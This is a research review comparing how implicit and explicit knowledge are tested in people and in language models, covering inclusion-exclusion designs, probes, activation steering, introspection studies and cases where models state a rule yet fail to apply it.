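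A repair test requires the learner to find and correct a fault, so a general sense that something is wrong is not enough. A fair scorer has to accept every valid correction. In the reversing grammar of Alamia and colleagues, for example, PPN is followed by HTT, so PPNHTH breaks the rule. Changing either the last letter to T or the first letter to N repairs it. The learner must also have no access to the examples during the test, since o3-mini repaired Ma and Xu's sentences by looking up similar ones in its prompt.

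### Timing and learning curves

Explicit learning might also show in how performance develops. A learner who tests one hypothesis after another should suddenly become faster and more accurate when they find the right one, whereas a learner who adjusts many small associations should improve gradually on both measures.

*Implicit and explicit processes in phonological concept learning* (2020) looked for these signs in nine experiments with 1,337 people. Participants learned, for instance, that the gender of an invented noun depended on how many syllables it had. Some chose between a right and a wrong word and received feedback, which encourages people to look for rules. Others only heard correct words.

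In all nine experiments, people who looked for a rule were more likely to state one. In eight, those who stated the correct rule did better on new words. But they had the predicted abrupt learning curve in only three experiments, and the predicted speed-up after their last error in only two. Neither appeared in any of the four experiments with more complex patterns. A gradual learning curve is therefore poor evidence that a learner has no explicit rule.

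Response times also don't work well for language models, which do the same amount of computation for every token. A rough counterpart is the number of tokens a reasoning model writes before answering. Researchers can plot a learning curve by testing a model after each example in its prompt or at intervals during fine-tuning, but the results from humans give little reason to rely on the curve's shape.

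### Naming a strategy and keeping to it

The closest work on language models tests recognising a pattern separately from producing it. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models records of rock-paper-scissors games. Some players chose at random in fixed proportions, such as rock half the time. Others followed a rule, such as copying the opponent's last move. The models had to pick each player's strategy from a list and then continue the game for 1,000 rounds.

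The models were generally worse at identifying the rule-followers. They mostly did worse with records of 1,000 rounds than with 100, although a simple statistical program identified every player at every length. Correctly naming the strategy was associated with following it better but did not guarantee it. The models were also given the true record up to each point and asked only for the next move, so that earlier mistakes could not build up.

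| Model | Next move wrong, all cases | Next move wrong when the model had named the strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 | 17.5% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 47.5% | 33.3% |

GPT-5-mini could pick the right description from the list and still get three moves in ten wrong. Models also sometimes produced moves that fitted the true rule without naming the player correctly. Looser scoring would have hidden these differences. In 42% of the 282 cases where a model had the strategy wrong, its overall proportions of rock, paper and scissors were within about two percentage points of the true ones.

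In a follow-up, the models continued a string of As, Bs and Cs in which the probability of each letter depended on the previous one, two, four or eight letters. Most did reasonably well up to four and badly at eight, and stating the probabilities in the prompt did not reliably fix this. A model can therefore fail a generation test for reasons other than lacking the information, although with eight letters there are 6,561 possible histories and there may be no short rule to know.

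Predicting a pattern is less demanding than using it on demand. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave open-weight models sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The models' predictions of the next symbol often came close to the theoretical optimum, at least when the process was not too random. This shows that the models were sensitive to the pattern, much as faster key presses do for people. The researchers did not ask the models to describe or avoid the pattern.

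### Following a stated rule and using one without reminders

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described features of fictional languages in plain English and asked models to write or translate using them, without giving any examples. They chose features that go against normal text, so a model that merely continued in a familiar way would get them wrong. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one of the five models, and some translations matched the answer key exactly, though results varied a good deal between models.

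These models had explicit instructions from the start, so the experiment can't show whether a model gains explicit knowledge from examples. It does show that language models can apply an unfamiliar rule against their habits, an ability that any test of control requires. One family of tasks distinguished between telling a model to use something and only mentioning it in the prompt. This matters because an instruction to avoid a pattern also mentions it, and the mention alone could make the pattern more likely.

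*IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use what they have learned without being reminded of it. Each of its 300 short conversations has a learning phase, a distraction and a test in which only the first attempt counts. In one type, the model learns an unusual procedure, such as a command that takes its destination before its source, and must use it after 10 to 15 misleading turns. In another, a tool repeatedly fails under certain conditions, and the model should avoid it when those conditions return. The third type measures whether an earlier passage on some theme influences the model's later creative writing.

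The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 65.3%, and GPT-5 scored 63.0%. Five doctoral students scored far higher. The models averaged 75.0% on items that required a learned preference but 17.6% on those that required them to hold back a response. Newer models may well have higher overall scores.

Qin and colleagues describe their subject as unconscious adaptation, but the conversation is only about 500 tokens long and still contains the procedure or the earlier failures when the test comes. A model could probably recite the procedure if asked. A failed test therefore shows that the model did not use available information unprompted, but the model may still know it explicitly. Asking for the rule after each failed test would distinguish failure to use the information from lack of explicit knowledge.

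### An inclusion and exclusion test for a language model

Researchers do not yet seem to have given a language model both of Jacoby's instructions for a pattern it had just learned. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) compares what three models write by default with what they can list on request, but does not ask them to suppress anything.

An experimenter could fine-tune a model on a repeating 12-symbol sequence built from four symbols. If each of the 12 possible pairs of different symbols occurs once, the last symbol alone does not predict the next one, but the last two do. Fine-tuning is better than putting examples in the prompt, where the model could look them up and avoid them. The experimenter would show the fine-tuned model two symbols and ask for a third that continues the pattern from its training, then ask in a separate prompt for one that does not. The third symbol could not repeat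 the second, so chance is one in three. The experimenter can read the probability of each symbol directly, which gives an inclusion and an exclusion score for each pair and avoids averaging over different items. A copy of the model trained on a different sequence would serve as the baseline.

| Inclusion | Exclusion | C | A | What the scores suggest | What else could produce them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
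| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | No knowledge of the pattern | The question fails to bring out what the model learned |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | Implicit sensitivity | The model ignores instructions to avoid things |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.33 | Explicit knowledge | The model thinks of the trained symbol, recognises it and picks another |
| 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.11 | Some explicit knowledge | The model always goes back to the symbol before last, which such a sequence may do only once in its 12 steps |

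The second row is a serious risk with language models. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to leave certain words out of their replies. Subtracting an internal representation of the request to include a word made the word rarer even when the prompt already said to leave it out. The instruction alone was therefore not fully effective, although the models almost certainly knew which word it meant. Fine-tuning on a repetitive sequence might weaken instruction-following further.

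To check for this, the experimenter could print the sequence in the prompt and tell the model to avoid it. If the model still produces the trained symbol 25% of the time, then 25%, rather than zero, is the best exclusion score to expect from a model with full explicit knowledge. The experimenter could also train the model on two sequences, each with its own label, and ask for one or the other, so that the model only has to follow a positive instruction. Norman and colleagues did this with grammars.

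In the last row, the equations wrongly indicate explicit knowledge because the model obeys the instruction without using the pattern. Its chance-level inclusion score reveals the error. A model with partial knowledge could do the same and be harder to detect, so the experimenter should check which wrong symbols it chooses and whether it chooses them equally often.

A test can ask for a transformed version of the pattern, so that a model can't pass just by avoiding the trained symbol. In a test Norman describes, people predict a target's next position on a square but answer with the position one or two steps round from it, depending on a cue. A model could likewise be asked to give the symbol that comes alphabetically after the correct one, or to write the sequence backwards. If it can write out its reasoning, it might recall the sequence first and then transform it step by step. That would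 count as explicit knowledge, since the model would have to produce the sequence outside the task in which it learned it. A failure might only mean that the model can't do the transformation, so the experimenter would need to check this by giving it the sequence in its prompt.

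## What a model encodes compared with what it says

In the test just described, the experimenter reads the probability of every symbol as well as the symbol the model picks. Researchers can also look for unstated knowledge by comparing a model's answers with the probabilities and activations that produced them.

### Sentence probabilities and questions about grammar

The probability a language model assigns to a sentence is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. In a direct test of grammar, researchers take two sentences that differ in one word, such as "The points system acts as a guide" and "The points system act as a guide", and check which one the model gives a higher probability. The sentences have to be this similar because length and rare words also lower a sentence's probability. In a metalinguistic test, researchers show the model the same pair and ask it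 which sentence is correct.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, gave both tests to 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used about 1,000 sentence pairs and worded the question in eight ways. Every model beat chance on both tests, so the models could handle the questions, but the two tests agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. Kappa is 0 if two methods agree only as often as their accuracy alone would produce, and 1 if they always agree. If two methods are each right on 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance and on 86.5% with a kappa of 0.25.

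Song and colleagues also tested whether a model answers by consulting its own probabilities. If it does, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. *Looking Inward* had found this kind of advantage after special training, though not for sycophancy or for properties of long answers. But a model always resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its answers will usually fit its own probabilities best even if it has no special access to them. Song and colleagues therefore included near-twins, copies of a model that differed only in the random numbers that training started from. The more alike two models' probabilities were, the better one model's answers predicted the other's probabilities. After accounting for this similarity, they found that a model had no advantage in predicting itself.

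The near-twins make this a strict test. Because two such models have almost the same probabilities, a model with access to its own probabilities would have only a small advantage, which the experiment could have missed. The weak agreement between the tests doesn't depend on this comparison, and it indicates that a model's answers about grammar and the sentences it tends to write draw on partly different information.

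### The inarticulate gap

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison in 101 languages. Their pairs test agreement, for example between a subject and its verb. They define the inarticulate gap as a model's accuracy on the direct test minus its accuracy on the metalinguistic test. They calculate it after post-training, which turns a base model, one that only continues text, into an assistant. The table gives the gap in percentage points for the largest model in each of six families. The columns group the languages by how much text they have in Common Crawl, a large archive of the web.

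| Model | Very high (7 languages, e.g. English) | High (38, e.g. Dutch) | Medium (20, e.g. Welsh) | Low or none (36, e.g. Gothic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyAya | 27.7 | 24.4 | 20.9 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3 | 23.3 | 27.2 | 29.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 13.3 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 4 | −6.6 | −9.1 | −4.4 | −4.2 |

The gap is often small in the last column because the models have little knowledge of those languages to leave unstated. Their direct accuracy there averages 62.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and Jumelet conclude that the gap occurs mainly in languages with plenty of data. The gap also shrinks as models get larger. In the best-documented languages, it fell from 23 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 4 for the largest.

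A positive gap may only mean that a model is bad at answering questions in this format. Llama 3 scored 79% on the direct test but 57% on the metalinguistic test, which is close to chance. Base models, which have had no training in answering questions, also show large gaps, and the languages with large gaps before post-training tended to have them afterwards. The metalinguistic test also requires the model to follow an instruction and reply with a number, so Shanks and St. John's advice to make tests of performance and awareness as alike as possible applies here.

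The gap can also close because direct accuracy falls, even if metalinguistic accuracy doesn't improve. In post-training, Gemma 4's direct accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76.1%, while its metalinguistic accuracy hardly changed, going from 84.4% to 82.3%. The resulting negative figures suggest that it can describe more grammar than it uses. But part of the fall may come from the test itself, because the post-trained models saw the sentences inside chat formatting while the base models saw plain text. A researcher therefore needs both scores, not just the difference between them.

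### How a probe works

Probabilities only show the end of the computation. A probe reads an earlier stage. To build one for truth, for example, a researcher collects statements known to be true or false, runs the model on each, and records the activations at one layer and one position in the text. These are typically a few thousand numbers, h₁, h₂ and so on. The researcher then fits weights so that a simple sum is high for true statements and low for false ones:

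score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here b is a constant. If the scores separate true from false statements not used in the fitting, the activations contain information about truth that a weighted sum can extract.

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Its success doesn't show that the model itself extracts or uses that property. The researcher chose the property and supplied the correct labels, and the model's later layers may not use the direction that the probe found. The information may also come straight from the wording of the text, without any processing by the model. Researchers can check for this by training a simple classifier on word counts alone to do the same task. To check whether the model uses the information, they have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

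Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to look for facts that models hold but do not express. They asked three open-weight models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. They scored the answers with a probe and with three measures taken from the model's outputs: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. The probe measured more knowledge than any of the output measures, by 40% on average, though the difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

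For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues had to add that answer themselves, so the model was reading it when the probe picked it out. People also read the right answer in a recognition test, and Dienes does not accept success on such a test as proof that learners are aware of their knowledge.

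### Represented but misread

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) combined probes with baselines and causal tests. Six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The texts were students' chat messages, parts of newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters, together with AI-written counterparts. Laubrock took each model's answer from the probabilities it gave to the words for "AI" and "human", and expressed the results as d′. A d′ of 0 is chance, 1.35 means an AI text scores as more AI-like than a human text 83% of the time, and a negative value means the human texts tend to score as more AI-like.

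The probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper texts and 3.70 for textbook summaries, so the models had encoded the differences. These were mostly ordinary differences in vocabulary and style, measurable without a language model. A classifier that counted words and word pairs did at least as well as the probes, scoring 1.73 on the chat messages.

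The models used little of this information in their answers. Many results were close to chance and some were well below it. The post-trained Qwen3, for example, had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper texts. Reluctance to answer "AI" can't explain this, because it lowers the score of every text equally, so features typical of human texts must have pushed the model towards "AI". On the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words and a formal style as signs of AI, but the AI messages in this set were less formal than the students'. Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average.

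Laubrock then found that post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged negated statements, such as the true statement "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The highest possible d′ was 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
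| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Probes could perfectly separate true statements from false ones in every base model, but four of the six models did not use this information properly in their answers. The Gemma base models' scores are less reliable because these models rarely gave either of the two answer words. For OLMo 2 and Apertus, Laubrock also trained probes on statements without "not" and applied them to the negated ones. These probes classified the negated statements the wrong way round, apparently because they tracked whether the city and the country belonged together. The base models' answers may have followed the same signal.

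To locate the effect of post-training, Laubrock swapped activations between versions of the same model from before and after the first stage of post-training. In the authorship task, swapping the activations at the text had no effect at layer 16 of 32, but swapping those at the question that followed carried over nearly all of the difference. Apertus judged the textbook summaries with a d′ of 0.43 before this training and −0.04 after it, and the trained version recovered to 0.41 when given the base version's activations at the question. Post-training had mainly changed how the model used the text to answer the question. In OLMo 2, however, swapping the activations at the negated statement in an earlier layer carried over up to 82% of the improvement, so there the training had also changed the representation.

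Laubrock also tested whether a little training could teach a model to use the information. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news texts with correct labels. Its d′ rose to 2.18 on the newspaper texts and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chat messages. Training with random labels left d′ near zero on the newspaper texts and textbook summaries. On the chat messages, the answers of the model trained with correct labels tended to follow the scores of a probe for AI-written news that Laubrock had fitted to the base model (rank correlation 0.68). The model had learned to use features it already encoded, including on texts where they were misleading.

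A model's yes-or-no answers can also leave out information that its confidence ratings contain. When Laubrock asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 about chat messages written by humans and by the two models, GPT-5.4 attributed at most 7% of its own messages to an AI, and Claude at most 14%. But Claude's confidence ratings, which can be collected without looking inside the model, separated AI messages from human ones with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the wording of the prompt.

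### Writing to the activations

Probes only read activations. Researchers can also change them, which shows more directly what they do. Bozoukov and colleagues looked for the smallest change that makes a model describe a habit it has learned, using the habits that Betley and colleagues had studied. They used a low-rank adapter, which changes a layer's output as follows:

output = Wx + cB(Ax)

Here W is the layer's original weights, x is its input, c is a constant, and A and B are the parts that training adjusts. In a rank-1 adapter, A is a single row of numbers and B is a single column. Ax is then one number, so the adapter can only add a scaled copy of B to the output.

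A single rank-1 adapter in one layer was enough to produce the high rates of correct self-description already reported for these models. Rank-32 adapters in every layer did no better on risk (100%) or insecure code (82%), and only somewhat better on the two target words (72% and 68%).

The researchers then replaced the adapter with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the activations regardless of the prompt. When they took the vector from the main direction in which the adapter had changed the activations, the models described their habits correctly nearly as often as with the adapter. They did so in 100% of replies for risk, 76% for insecure code, and 64% and 53% for the two words. A vector trained directly did slightly better than the adapter. The adapter can only add multiples of one vector, so it is not very surprising that a single vector could replace it. The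 result also shows that the multiple need not depend on the prompt, as Wang and colleagues had found for risk.

The vectors for different habits had little in common. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from −0.27 to 0.19 between the risk and insecure-code vectors. When the researchers removed everything the risk vectors shared with the code vectors, at least 92% of replies about risk were still correct. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that the model's self-awareness is specific to each habit. But the vectors contain only what fine-tuning added. The mechanism that turns them into words was probably already in the model, and it could be the same for every habit.

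*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examines what may be part of that machinery. The experimenters added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations, told the model they might have done so, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. At one injection strength, the post-trained Gemma 3 27B noticed 10.8% of the injections and never reported one that had not happened. The base model claimed to notice something in about 40% of trials, with or without an injection. Noticing a vector and naming its concept depended on largely separate parts of the network. In tests on another model, the ability to notice came from preference training, in which a model learns which of two replies is better, not from imitating example replies.

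*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that when the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests was removed, the model noticed 63.8% of injected concepts, and false alarms rose to 7.3%. The paper suggests that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which also suppresses accurate reports. A model asked about a learned habit may answer "no" for the same reason. It is otherwise uncertain how far the findings on injected concepts apply to habits. A habit that works like a steering vector resembles an injected concept, but it is part of how the model normally works rather than a sudden disturbance. The paper did not test whether models notice habits from fine-tuning.

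### Implicit knowledge, or information only the researcher has

If a researcher can decode a pattern from a model that can't state it, the model seems to have something like human implicit knowledge, such as English speakers' grasp of adjective order. Chen and Jumelet accordingly call a model's direct accuracy its "implicit" grammatical knowledge and its metalinguistic accuracy its "explicit" knowledge.

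*Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) defines implicit knowledge much more broadly, as whatever any algorithm could work out from a model's probabilities. It defines explicit knowledge as what someone can quickly and reliably get by sampling the model's answers. The paper's simplest example of implicit knowledge is the probability of a particular sentence, which a program can calculate at once but the model generally can't report. Sampling isn't a practical way to estimate it either, because a sentence with a probability of one in a trillion would turn up about once in a trillion samples.

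On this definition, much of a model's implicit knowledge is available only to the researcher. A laboratory can determine someone's blood group from a drop of blood, but we would not say that the person implicitly knows it, because the information in their blood has no influence on what they say or do about blood groups.

Psychologists' tests for implicit sensitivity require behaviour that follows the pattern. The direct grammar test meets this condition because the probabilities it measures determine what the model writes. A model that assigns a higher probability to "the system acts" will usually write it. The risk vector also meets the condition, since adding it changes the model's answers.

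The authorship probes mostly fail this test. Word counts revealed as much about authorship as the activations did, and the model's answers often contradicted the information in its activations. Fine-tuning on 2,000 labelled texts made the model use that information, but the model learned from the labels which features went with AI writing. Before fine-tuning, it had encoded the features without knowing what they indicated.

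The negated statements are harder to classify. Counting words can't show whether Bokaro is in China, so the base models must have supplied that fact and combined it with "not". Yet their answers did not reflect the result. Pushing the activations of OLMo 2 and Apertus along the direction that separated true from false did not reliably change their answers either, though the test may have been too weak to detect an effect. Laubrock uses a distinction from memory research and calls such information available but not accessible. It is closer to knowledge than a person's blood group is, because the model had to work it out, but it doesn't count as implicit sensitivity until some behaviour depends on it.

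The hidden facts in *Inside-Out* are a similar case. When Gekhman and colleagues let their probe choose among a model's sampled answers, accuracy rose by 12% relative to the model's usual answers. The improvement comes from the model and probe together, just as the Brussels networks bet well only after the experimenters added a second network to place the bets.

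## When the tests disagree

Most of the experiments so far compared two kinds of test, such as sorting strings and stating the rule. Agarwal used four sets of questions and a probe to test one model on one learned pattern, a ban on five ingredients. After training, the model seems to follow a rule it cannot state, but that conclusion depends on what each question measured.

### The recipe experiment

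Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in two ways to avoid five banned ingredients, which were garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. For imitation training, the untrained model wrote recipes for 900 dishes, and a program replaced each banned ingredient with a fixed substitute, such as olive oil for butter. The model then learned to produce the edited recipes, which never mentioned a ban. In reward training, the model wrote eight recipes for a dish and received a higher reward for recipes that left out more of the five ingredients.

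Agarwal then asked each version four questions about 100 new dishes:

- Compliance: which ingredients would you personally choose for this dish? The score is the share of answers with none of the five.
- Chef's ingredients: what would a professional chef use in the traditional dish? The score is the share of answers that correctly include at least one of the five.
- Naming: what would you use, and what would a traditional chef use that you would avoid? The score is the average number of the five that the model names as avoided.
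- Self and other: you have been trained to avoid certain ingredients, so which common ones would you not use that a typical chef would? The model passes if it names at least one of the five.

| | Untrained | Imitation training | Reward training | Reward depending on the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance | 4% | 90% | 92% | 3% |
| Chef's ingredients | 93% | 36% | 14% | 91% |
| Naming (out of 5) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
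| Self and other | 65% | 19% | 19% | 65% |

The last column comes from an attempt to teach a more selective rule. Training rewarded the model for leaving the ingredients out when asked what it would use, and for including them when asked what a chef would use. These rewards had opposite effects on the same words, and the model ended up including the ingredients almost everywhere.

Agarwal had expected reward training to preserve more of the model's ability to report the ban, because the model has to discover what earns the reward. Instead, imitation training preserved more. Agarwal's explanation is that both methods taught the model to suppress the five words in any context, which makes it hard for the model to name them as words it avoids. Imitation training did less damage because the recipes also contained a lot of ordinary cooking knowledge, while the reward depended only on the five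 words.

This explanation is plausible, but it undermines the idea that the model lost an ability to report its constraint. The untrained model had no constraint to report, so the drop from 0.48 to 0.16 ingredients named on average can't be a loss of explicit knowledge. Garlic, butter and sugar are common ingredients that many people avoid, so the untrained model could have scored 0.48, and 65% on the self-and-other question, by guessing. Nearly all the results in the table follow from how readily each version writes the five words. A version that writes them freely fails on compliance and does well on the other three questions, whatever it knows about itself.

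To measure knowledge of the constraint, an experimenter could train several copies of the model, each with a different list of avoided ingredients, all equally common. If a copy is more likely than the others to name the ingredients on its own list as avoided, it has learned something it can report.

### What the probe and the controls add

Agarwal also trained probes to predict, before the model began writing, which of the five ingredients its recipe would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for always predicting the usual outcome for each ingredient. The model did better than the probe, predicting its own recipes with 87.8% accuracy when asked what it would personally use. Agarwal concludes that the model could access the relevant information and failed only when it had to list its constraints on request.

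These figures don't seem to describe a model that followed the ban. Garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes, so at most 19% could have been free of all five ingredients. The trained models left out all five in 94% and 96% of the recipes they wrote for ordinary requests. Agarwal doesn't name the version behind the probe results, but it was probably one without the constraint. If so, the 87.8% figure shows that a model can predict what it will cook, but not whether it has access to a learned ban. The question is also almost the same as the compliance question, so the same answer could count both as obeying the ban and as reporting it.

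The probe's small advantage may have another source, as Agarwal acknowledges. The advantage came entirely from soy sauce and sugar, whose use varies widely between dishes. A probe could predict that a Scandinavian salmon dish contains no soy sauce just by recognising the cuisine.

A positive control checks that a test can detect something known to be there. Agarwal added 20 examples to the imitation training in which the model answered questions about itself by naming all five ingredients. The naming score stayed at 0.16, while compliance fell to 78% and the self-and-other score rose to 43%, still below the untrained model's score. Agarwal concludes that 20 examples were too few to outweigh 900 recipes. But the model may have learned the list and failed to produce it when asked a differently worded question about a particular dish. A safer control would be to put the list in the untrained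 model's prompt and then ask the naming question. If the model still scored badly, the problem would be the question.

The naming question also covers only one dish at a time, and few dishes traditionally contain all five ingredients. If the recipes used for the probe came from the untrained model, they contained 1.75 of the five on average, so a model that knew the ban perfectly would score roughly 1.75, not 5. A score of 0.16 is low even compared with 1.75. But the question also requires the model to know what a chef would use, and training had damaged its answers about chefs. A model that no longer lists garlic among a chef's ingredients has no reason to name garlic as the difference.

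The question probably fails Shanks and St. John's information criterion too, at least for imitation training. The model saw only finished recipes, and nothing in them showed where butter had been. It may have learned to cook with olive oil, which produces the right behaviour without knowledge of avoiding butter. An experimenter should ask which fat it uses before concluding that it is unaware of what guides its recipes.

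### Knowing a rule and failing to apply it

Models can also state a rule correctly and then fail to apply it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ICLWorld*, which has 160 tasks on computers and simulated robots. Each task has three versions with the same goal and starting situation but a different invented rule, such as an unusual text format or an order for stacking objects. The researchers showed three models videos of people following the rules in 54 of the tasks. Before a model acted, they asked it a multiple-choice question about the rule in a separate copy of the conversation, so its answer could not affect its actions.

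OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions about computer tasks correctly but completed only 57.7% of the tasks. For robot tasks, it answered 98.0% of the questions correctly but completed only 19.6% of the tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model, answered every question about robot tasks correctly but completed only 5.9% of the tasks. Models rarely succeeded after choosing the wrong rule.

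A failed robot task may only mean that the model dropped a block, and a multiple-choice question only requires a model to recognise a rule, which is easier than stating one. But execution mistakes probably don't explain every failure. GPT-6 Astra completed 75.7% of the computer tasks under one set of rules and 48.6% under each of the other two, although the goals and starting situations were the same. Liu and colleagues suggest that some rules fit the models' habits better than others. Some rules may also take more work to carry out. It would help to separate failures in which a model broke the rule from those in which it followed the rule but made some other mistake.

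Researchers can also help a model carry out the rule and see which score improves. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 programming tools for grid puzzles shown as pictures, its share of correct grids rose from 5.6% to 29.2%. The share of puzzles for which it stated the intended rule rose much less, from about 30% to 40%. Much of its difficulty had therefore been in reading the pictures or constructing the answer. Even with the tools, the researchers found visual errors, such as misplaced objects, in about half of o3's solutions.

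Zheng and colleagues had models play a text adventure, which takes a series of actions, and also asked them for the right weapon or procedure in a single reply. On item-choice tasks, direct answers scored higher than play, by 0.10 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.20 for Qwen3.5-27B on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks about the steps to follow, this gap grew to 0.27 for GPT-5.4-mini, but Qwen scored higher by playing. Models could earn partial credit in play by succeeding on a later attempt, which may explain Qwen's result.

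A rule can also be too hard to apply, even for a model that certainly has it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), putting the recommended decision rule in the prompts of three models playing poker did not reliably make them follow it more often. The paper attributes Haiku's result to misapplying the rule. DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely misapplied it but relied on poor estimates of its hand's strength.

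Sometimes a model drifts from a rule that it can still recite. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with five to eight firm constraints, then pressed them over several turns to make their proposals more novel or add components. The models restated the constraints almost perfectly when asked separately. Yet according to one AI judge, their final proposals departed from at least one constraint in 7.9% of runs for GPT-5.4 and 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. A second judge put the range at 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of the departures the first judge found stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it. Human raters, working on a smaller sample, found outright violations in 7.7% of proposals written in one go and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

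The constraints were still in the conversation, so the models could restate them just by copying. The experiment shows that the models still had access to the rules, but it provides little evidence about explicit knowledge of a pattern learned from examples.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested models on concepts they had already seen in training, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misclassified about 27% of examples (guessing would give 50%) and failed on 40% of requests to write or edit an example. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme. These models are now old, and definitions are common in training text, so the models may have done little more than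 recall the correct definitions.

Comparing overall scores can hide failures of this kind. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models in simulated markets where sellers compete over location. With one type of prompt, GPT-5-mini described the right strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried it out in the same percentage, and the paper concludes that the gap between the two had closed. But it also reports a gap of 14.8%, apparently because the model sometimes described the right strategy without carrying it out and sometimes did the reverse. Researchers therefore need to compare the tests case by case.

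*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a similar gap between what models can infer about other people's beliefs and how they act on those inferences. It lists three possible causes: the model lacks the ability, it has the ability but does not use it unprompted, or the information exists inside the model but does not affect its choice of action. Reminding the model just before it acts would test the second. To test the third, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for an unstated requirement in the activations of two open-weight models. For instance, someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash needs to bring the car, although the short distance suggests walking.

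Li and colleagues conclude only under two conditions that a model knows such a requirement but fails to use it: a probe must succeed, and activations copied from another run must be able to correct the decision. They also compare prompts with and without the requirement, because a model that always gives the cautious answer would otherwise seem to understand it.

### Patterns and competing explanations

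The table lists the main ways the tests disagree. A dash means the researchers did not use that kind of test in that example.

| Performance | Bets or confidence | Stated rule | Flexible use | Probe | Example | Competing explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above chance | – | None | – | – | Thirty people learned to sort strings from one of two grammars but could not state any of the rules | Implicit knowledge; a less sensitive test |
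| Above chance | Uninformative | – | – | – | GY located faint stimuli but did not bet high more often when he was right | Implicit knowledge; cautious betting |
| Above chance | "Random choice" | – | Slight | – | Norman's students picked the requested grammar 55% of the time while believing they were choosing at random | Implicit structural knowledge; "random" used loosely |
| Above chance | – | – | None | – | People in the Brussels experiment produced a trained sequence as often when told to avoid it | Implicit knowledge; a rule known but not used |
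| Above chance | – | Partly right | – | – | Ma and Xu's gpt-4o gave a rule that poorly matched its own answers | An invented explanation; a less sensitive test |
| High | – | Almost none | – | – | Agarwal's recipe models | A report suppressed by training; the wrong question; implicit knowledge |
| Low | – | Recognised | – | – | GPT-6 Astra on the robot tasks of Liu and colleagues | A rule known but not followed; a task too hard to carry out |
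| Below chance | – | – | – | Perfect | Laubrock's Apertus base model judging negated statements | Information the model does not use; information only the researcher can extract |

Most of these explanations can apply to more than one row, so the pattern alone rarely identifies the cause. Further experiments can separate them.

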